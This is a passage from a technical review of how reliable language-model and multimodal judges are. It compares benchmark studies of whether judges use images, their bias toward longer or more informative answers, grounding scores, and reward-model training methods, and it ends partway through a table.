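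Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how far human agreement exceeds the accuracy of the best surface-only predictor, a difference they call validation power. People agreed with one another on MT-Bench a little over 80% of the time, which would leave a gap of roughly 13 points, although the human and predictor figures may not cover exactly the same votes. In the worst case Chen and colleagues examined, a dataset that labels answers by how they were produced, the predictors were right on 99.6% of pairs, so we would learn almost nothing about a judge from its agreement with those labels.

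However, the predictors were trained on each benchmark's own labels, and they transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues could test a predictor from one benchmark on another in only two cases, with kappas of 0.157 and 0.109. Much of what the predictors learned was therefore specific to one dataset. A judge trained on similar data could learn the same quirks, but a general model given judging instructions has had less opportunity to.

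### Tools that generate the edits

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND that produces tests of this kind for text judges. The user supplies a benchmark and a judge with its instructions. One model rewrites the benchmark's answers, another checks the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject them.

A "label flip" test rewrites an answer so that it deserves the opposite verdict. Other tests keep the content but change the layout, paraphrase the answer, or make it longer or shorter, so the verdict should stay the same. The harness can also repeat identical items, write answers that deserve a particular mark, and edit records of AI agents at work to add or remove a violation.

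Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks and found that none was reliable on all of them. Most tests had only about 10 to 16 items, and with 10 items a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

The scores are also not S and R, because the harness compares each verdict with the expected label, not with the judge's own verdict on the original. On student essays marked from 1 to 6, the judges averaged 35% in the hardest layout test, but they averaged only 37.5% on repeated, unedited essays. Most of the low score therefore probably comes from disagreement with the benchmark's marks. The low score is weak support for Dev and colleagues' conclusion that formatting disturbs judges more than rewording does.

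The tests on agents are more revealing. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of 32 records correctly, but they made different errors. Claude was right on 15 of the 16 records edited to meet the rules and 11 of the 16 edited to break them, so it mostly missed violations. Gemini was right on 12 of the first group and 14 of the second, so it mostly raised false alarms.

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that a fixed list of edits can't suit every criterion. Formatting is irrelevant to whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it matters for professionalism. Extra detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage. In SANE, an AI agent reads the judge's criterion, designs suitable edits and states how the score should respond. One test for toxicity adds a condescending remark without swear words, and the score should not fall.

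SANE produced 77 usable groups of tests across five criteria, and the harness produced 21. Ludwick and Hsiao then ranked 11 judge models by their results on each method's faithfulness tests, and compared the rankings with one based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the harness. Some of the difference may be because SANE had more test cases (165 versus 55). SANE's main weakness is that GPT-5.2, not people, decided whether each test was sound. A model in the same role rejected all 12 strength edits in Chen and colleagues' early version, so SANE may also leave out changes that models tend to overlook.

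### From scientific sentences to images

The average R of 0.319 should not be used as an estimate for multimodal judges, because R depends on the edits as well as the judge. M-JudgeBench's scores on planted errors cannot provide that estimate either, because its judges saw each altered answer beside the original, and Chen, Yao and colleagues did not include the matching harmless edits needed to calculate S.

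Claims about images can go beyond the evidence in the same ways as scientific claims. If a chart shows higher sales in one region in 2023, an answer might claim higher sales in every region, or present a possible cause as definite. A multimodal judge must read the chart correctly to notice either error, so a low R could come from poor perception or poor judgment.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that multimodal judges often failed to penalise answers that contradicted the image, sometimes because they misread it and sometimes even though they had read it correctly. The researchers distinguished the two cases by asking the judge about the image directly. This supports the idea that multimodal judges also have low sensitivity, but the study did not measure invariance.

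The problem with gold labels carries over more directly to multimodal judges. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that multimodal reward models lost little accuracy on familiar kinds of data when the researchers removed the images. The models had learned shortcuts from the text that failed on unfamiliar data. Developers of multimodal benchmarks could easily check for such shortcuts, since a surface-only predictor requires just the answers and their labels.

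## Whether a judge uses the image

The most direct way to find out whether a judge uses the image is to remove the image and measure how far the judge's accuracy falls. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) did this with six judges in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, after correcting human labels that they considered wrong. They used two sets of response pairs, VL-RewardBench and the pair-comparison part of the 2024 benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

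| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 42.6 |

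Seeing the image raised the judges' scores by 1.9 to 4.0 points on VL-RewardBench. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, it raised them by at most 2.9 points, and two judges scored slightly higher without it.

The gains look small partly because the judges were not far above guessing to begin with. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, corrects for guessing with the formula

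share retained = (accuracy without image − guessing) ÷ (accuracy with image − guessing).

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on response pairs. Without the image, GPT-4o kept 94% of its accuracy above that level on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 71% on VL-RewardBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 59% on VL-RewardBench, so the image seems more important than a 2.5-point gain suggests.

The image can also change many verdicts while raising accuracy only slightly. Out of 100 verdicts, accuracy rises by one point if the image corrects one verdict, and also if it corrects 11 and makes 10 others wrong. The comparison therefore shows that the image helped these judges little overall, but not how often it changed their verdicts.

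### The pull of the more informative answer

In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, a judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first gives an invented name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The second correctly says that the name is not visible. The judge picks the first answer, although the same model replies that the image does not show the name when asked the question directly.

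Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. They define an informative answer as one that goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. They had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in every pair without showing it the image. In two samples of 100 pairs, its choices matched people's on 91% and 94% of the pairs.

People preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, so a program that always picked that answer would score about 68%. Zou and colleagues tested eight judges with ordinary instructions, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored slightly less (67.6%). A judge can score well without looking at the image because the answer that is right about the image usually also reads better.

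GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the pairs in which people preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of the rest. Zou and colleagues use this difference to measure bias toward more informative answers. It was 59.0 points for GPT-4o, 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.5 for Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, GPT-4o would have scored about 56%.

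The judges made some use of the image. It helped them more on the pairs where the less informative answer was better, and removing it increased the bias by up to 18.6 points. Zou and colleagues assume that people judged those pairs by correctness, but a person might also prefer a shorter answer because it keeps to the question. Some of the judges' errors on those pairs may therefore have nothing to do with vision.

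Length explains only part of the bias. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer without adding information, then kept the pairs whose answers differed by no more than five words. The bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Models also do well without images when they answer questions rather than judge answers. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on visual benchmarks when they received no image. But this depends heavily on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions written to require the image, and models answered the easiest kind correctly 40–69% of the time with the image and 5–9% without it. Judge benchmarks could likewise use pairs of answers whose text gives no clue to which is better.

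### Seeing the mistake and accepting it anyway

The park example suggests that a judge may read an image correctly and then fail to use what it has read. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* measured how often this happens, using pairs in which one answer contained a planted mistake about the image but was otherwise well reasoned. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of pairs. In 14.0% of all pairs it also got a direct question about the image wrong, but in 16.4% it misjudged the pair despite answering that question correctly. For Flex-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge, these two rates were 9.4% and 14.1%. More than half of each judge's errors therefore occurred on pairs where it had answered the question about the image correctly.

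If judges don't use all the information they can get from an image, having them write it down before judging might help. Zou and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, the judge answers the question itself and uses its answer as a reference. In the second, called BIRCH, the judge corrects both candidate answers against the image, merges them into one text and compares the originals with it. The table shows GPT-4o's results on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the published accuracies, and a negative c here means the judge favours the more informative answer.

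| Method | Right when the more informative answer is better (%) | Right when the less informative answer is better (%) | Overall (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 85.3 | 26.3 | 66.5 | 0.42 | −0.84 |
| Own answer as reference | 80.7 | 31.8 | 65.1 | 0.39 | −0.67 |
| BIRCH | 90.1 | 45.3 | 75.8 | 1.17 | −0.70 |

GPT-4o favoured informative answers less when it used its own answer as a reference, but it was no better at telling which answer was right. One problem was that the judge rejected correct details because its own answer had not mentioned them. BIRCH avoids this by covering every detail in both candidates, and GPT-4o's ability to separate better from worse answers rose sharply. However, BIRCH roughly doubles the judging time, and GPT-4o still did worse than guessing when the less informative answer was better.

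### Nine edits to the input

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested judges that score a single answer from 1 to 10. Its 1,804 items are based on images from 29 existing datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new questions that need both the image and the text, and 12 people checked them. Each item pairs an original input with an edited one, while the answer being scored stays the same.

Five of the edits remove or replace something the judge needs, so the score should fall. The other four should not change the score. The last column gives the average result over 26 models, some of which the researchers ran both with and without extended reasoning.

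| Edit | What the score should do | Average result (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Black out the image | Fall | 0.287 |
| Delete the question | Fall | 0.317 |
| Black out the image and delete the question | Fall | 0.547 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | Fall | 0.976 |
| Substitute an unrelated image | Fall | 0.516 |
| Add a description of the image to the question | Stay the same | 0.856 |
| Add an unrelated image to a text-only question | Stay the same | 0.905 |
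| Change the image's appearance, for example its contrast | Stay the same | 0.835 |
| Write the question or a keyword from it on the image | Stay the same | 0.874 |

Let *y* be the score for the original input and *ŷ* the score after the edit. For edits that should lower the score, the measure is Bias-Deviation (BD):

BD = average of max(*y* − *ŷ*, 0) ÷ (*y* − 1), over items with *y* > 1.

For edits that should make no difference, it is Bias-Conformity (BC):

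BC = average of 1 − |*y* − *ŷ*| ÷ max(*y* − 1, 10 − *y*).

Suppose a judge's score falls from 9 to 8. It could have fallen by at most eight points, to 1, so BD is 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125. Eight points is also the largest possible change in either direction, so BC is 1 − 1 ÷ 8 = 0.875. A one-point drop is therefore close to a failure if the image was removed, but close to ideal if only its contrast was adjusted.

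Some of the supposedly harmless edits can change whether a statement about the image is correct. These edits include mirroring the image and turning it upside down, and mirroring can make a true statement about left and right false. The test would penalize a judge that correctly lowered its score for that reason.

### Why the overall average needs care

Lee and colleagues average the nine results into an overall score. The table gives separate averages for the five edits that should lower a judge's score and the four that should not. These averages come from the published results, except in the last two rows, which are calculated for hypothetical judges.

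| Judge | Image blacked out (BD) | Unrelated image (BD) | Average BD | Average BC | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.423 | 0.760 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.761 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.616 |
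| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.570 |
| Same score every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.444 |
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

When the image was blacked out, GPT-5.1's BD was 0.192 and Gemini 3 Pro's was 0.912. An answer that first scored 9 would lose about 1.5 points from GPT-5.1 and 7.3 from Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 would still rate the answer above 7, even though it couldn't check the answer's claims about the image.

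A judge that gave every answer a 7 without reading anything would score 0 on the five BD tests and 1 on the four BC tests, for an average of 4 ÷ 9 = 0.444. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score of 0.570 is only about 0.13 higher. LLaVA-Critic-72B had the steadiest scores in the study, but they hardly changed when the image was removed. Lee and colleagues recognised part of this problem and reported how much each judge's scores varied between items, so that readers could spot a judge that gave nearly constant scores.

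BD counts falls in the score but ignores rises. A judge that picked every score at random would get a BD of 0.30, because many of its scores would fall by chance. A moderate BD is therefore good evidence of sensitivity only when the judge's scores are otherwise stable.

Judges sometimes noticed the problem but did not penalise it. In one item, the answer adds up figures from a financial report and compares the sum with the total budget. When a picture of elephants replaced the report, the judge recognised that the image was unrelated but decided this did not matter, and checked only whether the answer was internally consistent. Lee and colleagues also let three judges decline to give a score. GPT-5 mini declined 17% of the time. Excluding those cases lowered its average BD for the three edits that removed something from 0.223 to 0.153, so being forced to score impossible items did not cause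 its low sensitivity.

When Lee and colleagues instructed judges to make a separate check of the question, image and answer, Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score rose from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.612 to 0.645, while LLaVA-Critic-7B's barely changed.

A black image is also easy to recognise, so a judge could lower its score whenever it saw one yet read ordinary images badly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found signs of this in four proprietary judges, which changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but 57% when it was replaced with one from another item. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 90% and 33%. Researchers need to change what an image shows to test whether a judge reads it.

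### Editing the image to make a false claim true

Khanbayov and Kurban built GroundJudge to test whether a judge uses the image. For example, a chart might have a bar at 40. A clean answer gives the bar's value as 40, and a corrupted answer gives it as 60 but is otherwise the same. The researchers would then redraw the bar at 60, which makes the corrupted answer true. A judge that uses the image should reject the corrupted answer with the original chart and accept it with the edited one.

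Judges might also change their verdicts for no good reason, so each one sees a re-encoded copy of the original image in which the content is the same. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is

VGS = F − N,

where F is the share of verdicts that change after the edit that makes the claim true, and N is the share that change after the re-encoding. In the terms used for text-only judges, F is sensitivity and 1 − N is invariance. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and so does one that always gives the same verdict. An ideal judge scores 1. A judge that reads every image correctly and then reverses the right verdict also scores 1, because VGS measures use of the image and not accuracy.

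A judge may have a low VGS because it ignores the image or because it looks at the image but misses the edit. For example, it might have read the bar correctly at 40 but failed to notice that it now stands at 60. Khanbayov and Kurban add a second measure, the detection rate (D), which is the share of items on which the judge scores the clean answer above the corrupted one when shown the unedited image. If a judge cannot tell from the text alone which answer is corrupted, its D can exceed 50% only by luck or by using the image.

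### How to estimate the missed edits

Under certain assumptions, the two measures reveal how much worse a judge reads the edited images than the originals. Let p₁ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, and p₂ the same share for the edited images. The argument assumes that:

- the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of that detail matches the answer's claim, and any randomness in the judge is the same for every version of the image;
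- the text gives no clue to which answer is corrupted, and the judge scores both by the same standard;
- when the judge misreads the original image, it never happens to read the exact false value in the corrupted answer.

When shown the original chart, the judge prefers the clean answer exactly when it reads the bar as 40. The detection rate D therefore equals p₁, the share of original charts it reads correctly.

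Now take the corrupted answer alone. With the original chart, the third assumption means that the judge never reads the bar as 60, so the claim never matches. With the edited chart, the claim matches exactly when the judge reads the bar correctly. The verdict changes in just those cases, so F = p₂ and VGS = p₂ − N. Subtracting gives the identity:

p₁ − p₂ = (D − VGS) − N.

For LLaVA-OneVision on chart questions, D was 0.65, VGS was 0.21 and N was 0.03, which gives 0.41. If the assumptions hold, the judge read 65% of the original charts correctly and only 24% of the edited ones.

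Khanbayov and Kurban's edit-miss rate is a net difference, so it can understate the share of items on which a judge reads the original image correctly but misses the edit. Items on which the judge misreads the original but reads the edited image correctly cancel out some of those misses.

The third assumption also fails when a detail has only two possible values, because any misreading must then produce the false one. Details are limited to two values in two of the study's four datasets, including HallusionBench, which supplies half of the main results. The identity doesn't apply to those two datasets in this form, though VGS and the detection rate can still be compared.

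### Nine judges and six false alarms

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets, which gives 36 judge-dataset pairs, or cells. The 18 primary cells use 100 chart questions from ChartQA and 104 items from HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucinations. People checked 50 edits from each and found them all valid. The two secondary datasets have only 16 and 22 items.

| Judge | ChartQA, VGS | ChartQA, detection | HallusionBench, VGS | HallusionBench, detection |
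|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

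The detection rate was higher than VGS in all 18 primary cells, by 0.32 on average, and the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them. The researchers estimate that the typical judge acted on only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read. They had seen this pattern before working out the theory. To test it properly, they predicted the same ordering for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before running it, and the prediction held on all four datasets.

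Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected planted misreadings of the chart in 21% of ChartQA items, but it detected planted errors of logic in 82% of the same items. Its low detection rate for misreadings therefore seems to come from difficulty checking the image rather than a general failure to find mistakes.

Suppose a developer rejects any judge with a VGS below 0.20. In six of the 36 cells, four of them primary, this rule would reject a judge whose detection rate was above 50%. Khanbayov and Kurban count these six rejections as certified false alarms, meaning that the judge did use the image.

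The certificate is weaker than it appears because the researchers give no margins of error for the detection rates. Llama's 51% on 100 chart questions has a margin of about plus or minus 10 points, and InternVL3's 58% on HallusionBench has a margin of 9. By the usual formula, only two of the six detection rates are clearly above 50%: Claude Sonnet 4.5's 71% on HallusionBench and Llama's 100% on the larger of the two secondary datasets. Testing more items would settle whether the other four are real false alarms. They may be, because a judge that often gives both answers the same score would need less than 50% to show that it used the image.

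### A perfect detection rate and a grounding score of zero

Llama's 100% comes from 22 questions in which a map highlights one US state and the judge assesses an answer naming its capital. Llama preferred the clean answer every time, a detection rate of 1.00, but its VGS was 0.00. A developer who looked only at VGS would conclude that Llama ignored the map.

Llama's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off between "accept" and "reject", so its verdicts didn't change. The identity gives an edit-miss rate of 1.00, which wrongly implies that Llama read every original map and missed every edit. When Khanbayov and Kurban asked Llama directly which state the map highlighted, the accuracy of its replies differed from its detection rate by 0.86, although the identity requires the two to be equal. Llama is therefore a poor example of a missed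 edit, though it is a good example of a false alarm.

The map questions also show how hard it is to remove clues from the text. In the first version, the answer named the highlighted state, so a judge could spot the wrong capital from general knowledge. In a later version, the false capital was usually missing from the list of options, which was also a clue. Fixing these problems cut the dataset from 48 questions to 22, and one judge still detected 64% of the errors without the image. A fifth dataset, of ordinary photographs, was excluded because only 70% of its edits worked.

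Another way to separate reading an image from judging it is to give the judge the same information in words. Zhang and colleagues did this with their simulated grid world, where each successful run of an agent has a matching run that fails. GPT-5.4 accepted the success and rejected the failure in 46.9% of 98 such pairs when it saw images, and in 76.5% when it received the simulator's description of each scene. Many of its errors apparently came from misreading the images, but it still misjudged at least one run in almost a quarter of the pairs when it received descriptions instead.

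### Picking the right answer from several

Developers often use a judge to pick the best of several answers, so a grounding test would be most useful if it predicted mistakes in that task. Khanbayov and Kurban had eight of the judges choose between the clean answer and several corrupted ones. Neither measure reliably predicted how often a judge chose wrongly. VisualPRM had the highest VGS of the eight on ChartQA but picked a wrong answer 42% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a VGS of 0.04, did so about 10% of the time.

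If the detection rate is useful, judges with higher rates should make fewer wrong choices, giving a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.66 on the map questions but +0.60 on ChartQA, and with eight judges, neither could be distinguished from chance. The measures may still be informative about what they test directly, because noticing one edit is a different task from choosing among several answers.

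The researchers also expected judges to notice larger edits more easily, but when they redrew bars in ChartQA by different amounts, VGS did not rise with the size of the change for three of four judges. Like M-JudgeBench's planted errors, all of these errors were synthetic, so the results may not carry over to natural ones. A developer who needs a judge to choose between answers about charts would learn more from the judge's error rate on real answers to chart questions than from either grounding measure.

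## How judges are trained, and what the training improves

A developer whose judge ignores the image or favours answers of a certain length can try to correct this through training. Most training data, like the benchmarks, consists of pairs of answers with the better one labelled. What the judge learns depends on how the training uses the label and how the two answers differ.

### Three ways to learn from a response pair

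A scoring head gives each answer a number, r. The usual training loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is better. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training changes the model to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

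Adding 10 to both answers' scores leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, and *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* notes that this shift can differ from one question to the next. A score of 0.8 may therefore mean different things for two questions, which is a problem for anyone who filters data with a fixed cut-off. One remedy is to train on single answers as well as pairs. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) combines a pairwise loss with a right-or-wrong classification loss, and trains its judges without reinforcement learning.

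A verdict-writing judge learns to produce text. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained UnifiedReward on about 236,000 judgments of images, videos and answers about them. The target text is a score or a sentence such as "response 1 is better than response 2", with an explanation where the source dataset has one. Training minimizes cross-entropy loss, which raises the probability of each word in the target.

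This training raised a LLaVA-OneVision model's score on VL-RewardBench from 29.6% to 66.1%. Training only on judgments of answers about images gave 47.4%, and repeating those examples to match UnifiedReward's number of training steps gave 49.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to judge several tasks together improves judgment on each one. But repetition adds no new examples, so this comparison can't show whether the gain came from mixing tasks or from having more data. Stronger evidence for mixing comes from a judge trained on only 40,000 examples, split evenly between four tasks, which scored 58.1%, compared with 47.4% for the single-task judge trained on 50,000.

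A reasoning judge writes out a comparison before its verdict. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, had GPT-4o write comparisons for 200,000 pairs and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on the harder pairs, those where GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts to match the label or had failed three times. Some of those failures may reflect wrong labels, the same risk that M-JudgeBench runs with its hardest questions. The reward was

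reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format.

A correct verdict that follows from the reasoning and has the right format receives a reward of 2, and a wrong verdict receives at most 0.5. Zhang and colleagues added the consistency term because the judge's reasoning sometimes favoured one answer while its verdict named the other. A second model assesses consistency, and its score is multiplied by the result, so the judge receives no reward for consistency when its verdict is wrong.

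They also trained other kinds of judge on the same pairs, starting from the same model. The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench in per cent.

| Training | General requests | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | 56.7 | 56.0 | 48.7 | 56.4 |
| Written critique, then scoring head | 61.0 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuning on written comparisons | 59.9 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
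| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 |

Zhang and colleagues think the written comparisons did better than the scoring heads mainly because the judge sees both answers together. Reinforcement learning then added 13.4 points on hallucination and less than 5 on each of the other categories. The category breakdown calls for some caution because the scores in the last row, weighted by VL-RewardBench's mix of pairs, would average about 77%, not 71.9%.

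Overlap between the training data and the test could explain part of the hallucination gain. R1-Reward's training data included samples from RLAIF-V and POVID, two datasets that also supplied pairs for VL-RewardBench, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe removing the overlap. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs in RLAIF-V's training set. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of those pairs right, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on them, but had no lead on the other 921 pairs.

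Zhang and colleagues also sampled up to 15 verdicts per pair. Taking the majority of the 15 raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.5%. At least one verdict was correct for nearly every pair, which they interpret as a sign that the judge could potentially classify all of them correctly. The majority vote is a fairer test, because 15 coin flips would also include the correct verdict almost every time.

On M-JudgeBench's 1,364 pairs of similar-length reasoning, R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think, which both write long comparisons, did no better than the plain UnifiedReward. R1-Reward scored 52.0%, up from 47.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the untrained model it started from. A version of the plain UnifiedReward built on the same model scored 56.6%. Its long-reasoning successor, UnifiedReward-Think, scored 55.5% and was introduced in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*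 (2025).

### Judge-MCTS: pairs built around length and correctness

Chen and colleagues, who built M-JudgeBench, attribute judges' weaknesses to their training data. They vary how the answers to a question differ, whereas developers usually collect more kinds of question. Their method, Judge-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible sequences of steps and spends more effort on the promising ones.

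The root of the tree is an image and a question, and each node below it is a reasoning step. On a question like the GDP example, one branch might subtract subsidies on products while another forgets them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposes the steps, and the search chooses which branch to extend from the model's own probabilities and an estimate of whether the branch will end correctly. Seed1.6-VL acts as a judge to guide the selection. Chen and colleagues keep poor branches as well as good ones, so one question can yield short and long answers, both correct and wrong. They combine these in four ways:

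| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What length reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | Short, wrong | Little |
| Long, correct | Long, wrong | Little |
| Short, correct | Long, wrong | The shorter answer is right |
| Long, correct | Short, wrong | The longer answer is right |

If the last two kinds are equally common, a judge can't do well on them by learning a rule about length. The paper doesn't report how many pairs of each kind it used.

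Chen and colleagues trained their M-Judger judges in two ways. They trained M-Judger-SFT by supervised fine-tuning on about 142,000 pairs from open datasets plus 13,000 from the tree search. For M-Judger-RL, they started with a model fine-tuned on the open pairs alone, then used reinforcement learning on the 13,000 tree-search pairs and 16,000 open ones, with rewards for the right verdict and the right format. Unlike R1-Reward's developers, Chen and colleagues removed training questions that overlapped with the test benchmarks.

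### Where the 8B model's gain came from

The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B at each stage, as the paper's summary reports it.

| Training | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench, without safety | M-JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.91 | 65.74 | 50.78 |
| Open pairs | 77.15 | 65.41 | 53.48 |
| Open and tree-search pairs (M-Judger-SFT) | 76.82 | 65.67 | 57.46 |
| Open pairs, then reinforcement learning (M-Judger-RL) | 80.75 | 65.52 | 62.42 |

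Chen and colleagues describe their final model, M-Judger-RL, as the state of the art on all three benchmarks, but in their own results another model scored higher on each one. R1-Reward scored 80.10% on Multimodal RewardBench, nearly 15 points above M-Judger-RL. A version of UnifiedReward that they fine-tuned on the open pairs alone scored 81.64% on VL-RewardBench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.76% on M-JudgeBench. Among the small judges, M-Judger-RL was the best only on M-JudgeBench.

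Most of the rise on VL-RewardBench came before tree search was used in training. Open pairs added 13.2 points, and reinforcement learning added another 3.6. Ordinary data can produce a gain of that size. Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen3-VL-8B on only the verdict labels from a multilingual version of Multimodal RewardBench, and reported a 14% improvement on their multilingual VL-RewardBench. On Multimodal RewardBench itself, none of Chen and colleagues' training helped the 8B model.

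The tree search appears to make a difference on M-JudgeBench. The next table shows the published subtask scores as numbers of correct verdicts. It also shows the result expected from a judge that always picks the shorter answer when the lengths differ greatly and guesses otherwise.

| Pairs | Untrained | Open pairs | M-Judger-SFT | M-Judger-RL | Shorter-answer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of similar length (1,364) | 876 | 881 | 912 | 924 | 682 |
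| Bare correct answer (960) | 26 | 41 | 147 | 342 | 960 |
| Short reasoning correct, long wrong (325) | 212 | 293 | 272 | 238 | 325 |
| Long reasoning correct, short wrong (325) | 169 | 87 | 132 | 167 | 0 |
| Planted errors (738) | 644 | 683 | 670 | 665 | 369 |
| Total (3,712) | 1,927 | 1,985 | 2,133 | 2,336 | 2,336 |

The paper's subtask scores differ slightly from its summary figures. The subtask scores give 51.9% for the untrained model and 62.9% for M-Judger-RL, while the summary gives 50.8% and 62.4%. The difference is larger for the untrained 4B model, whose accuracy on planted errors is 85.0% by the subtask scores and 73.7% in the summary. These differences don't change where the 8B model's gain came from.

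M-Judger-RL got 409 more pairs right than the untrained model, and 316 of those (77%) were pairs with a bare correct answer. The fine-tuned judges show the same pattern. When Chen and colleagues added tree-search pairs to the open data for six base models, between 72% and 88% of each model's resulting gain came from pairs with a bare correct answer.

This part of the gain may not reflect better judgment. M-Judger-RL picked the bare correct answer in 342 of 960 pairs, while random guessing would have picked it in about 480. Untrained LLaVA, which is close to guessing on most of the benchmark, picked it in 341. Training may have taught the judge to recognise more correct answers to very hard questions, or it may only have weakened its preference for answers with reasoning. Pairs with a bare wrong answer would show which explanation is right, but M-JudgeBench has none.

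After training, the judge got exactly as many pairs right as the shorter-answer rule, but it did not learn that rule. It got 242 more of the similar-length pairs right than the rule would, and it also got 167 of the pairs in which the longer answer was correct, which the rule would always get wrong. Its accuracy on similar-length pairs rose from 64.2% to 67.7%, which a preference for short answers can't explain. For two separate samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.6 points, so one model's result isn't conclusive. But adding tree-search pairs to fine-tuning improved all six base models on similar-length pairs, by 0.3 to 3.1 points, so the training probably improved the judges' ability to compare reasoning by a few points at most.

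The tree-search pairs were less useful for finding planted errors. Adding them to fine-tuning lowered accuracy on that category for four of the six base models. This may be because the pairs mostly contrast correct solutions with wrong ones, which gives little practice at spotting flawed reasoning that leads to a correct result.

### Open data taught a preference for short answers

The 8B model changed as follows on pairs that compare short reasoning with long reasoning. Discriminability (d′) and criterion (c) are calculated from the two accuracies, and a positive c means the model leans towards the shorter answer.

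| Training | Right when short is correct (%) | Right when long is correct (%) | Picks the shorter answer (%) | d′ | c |
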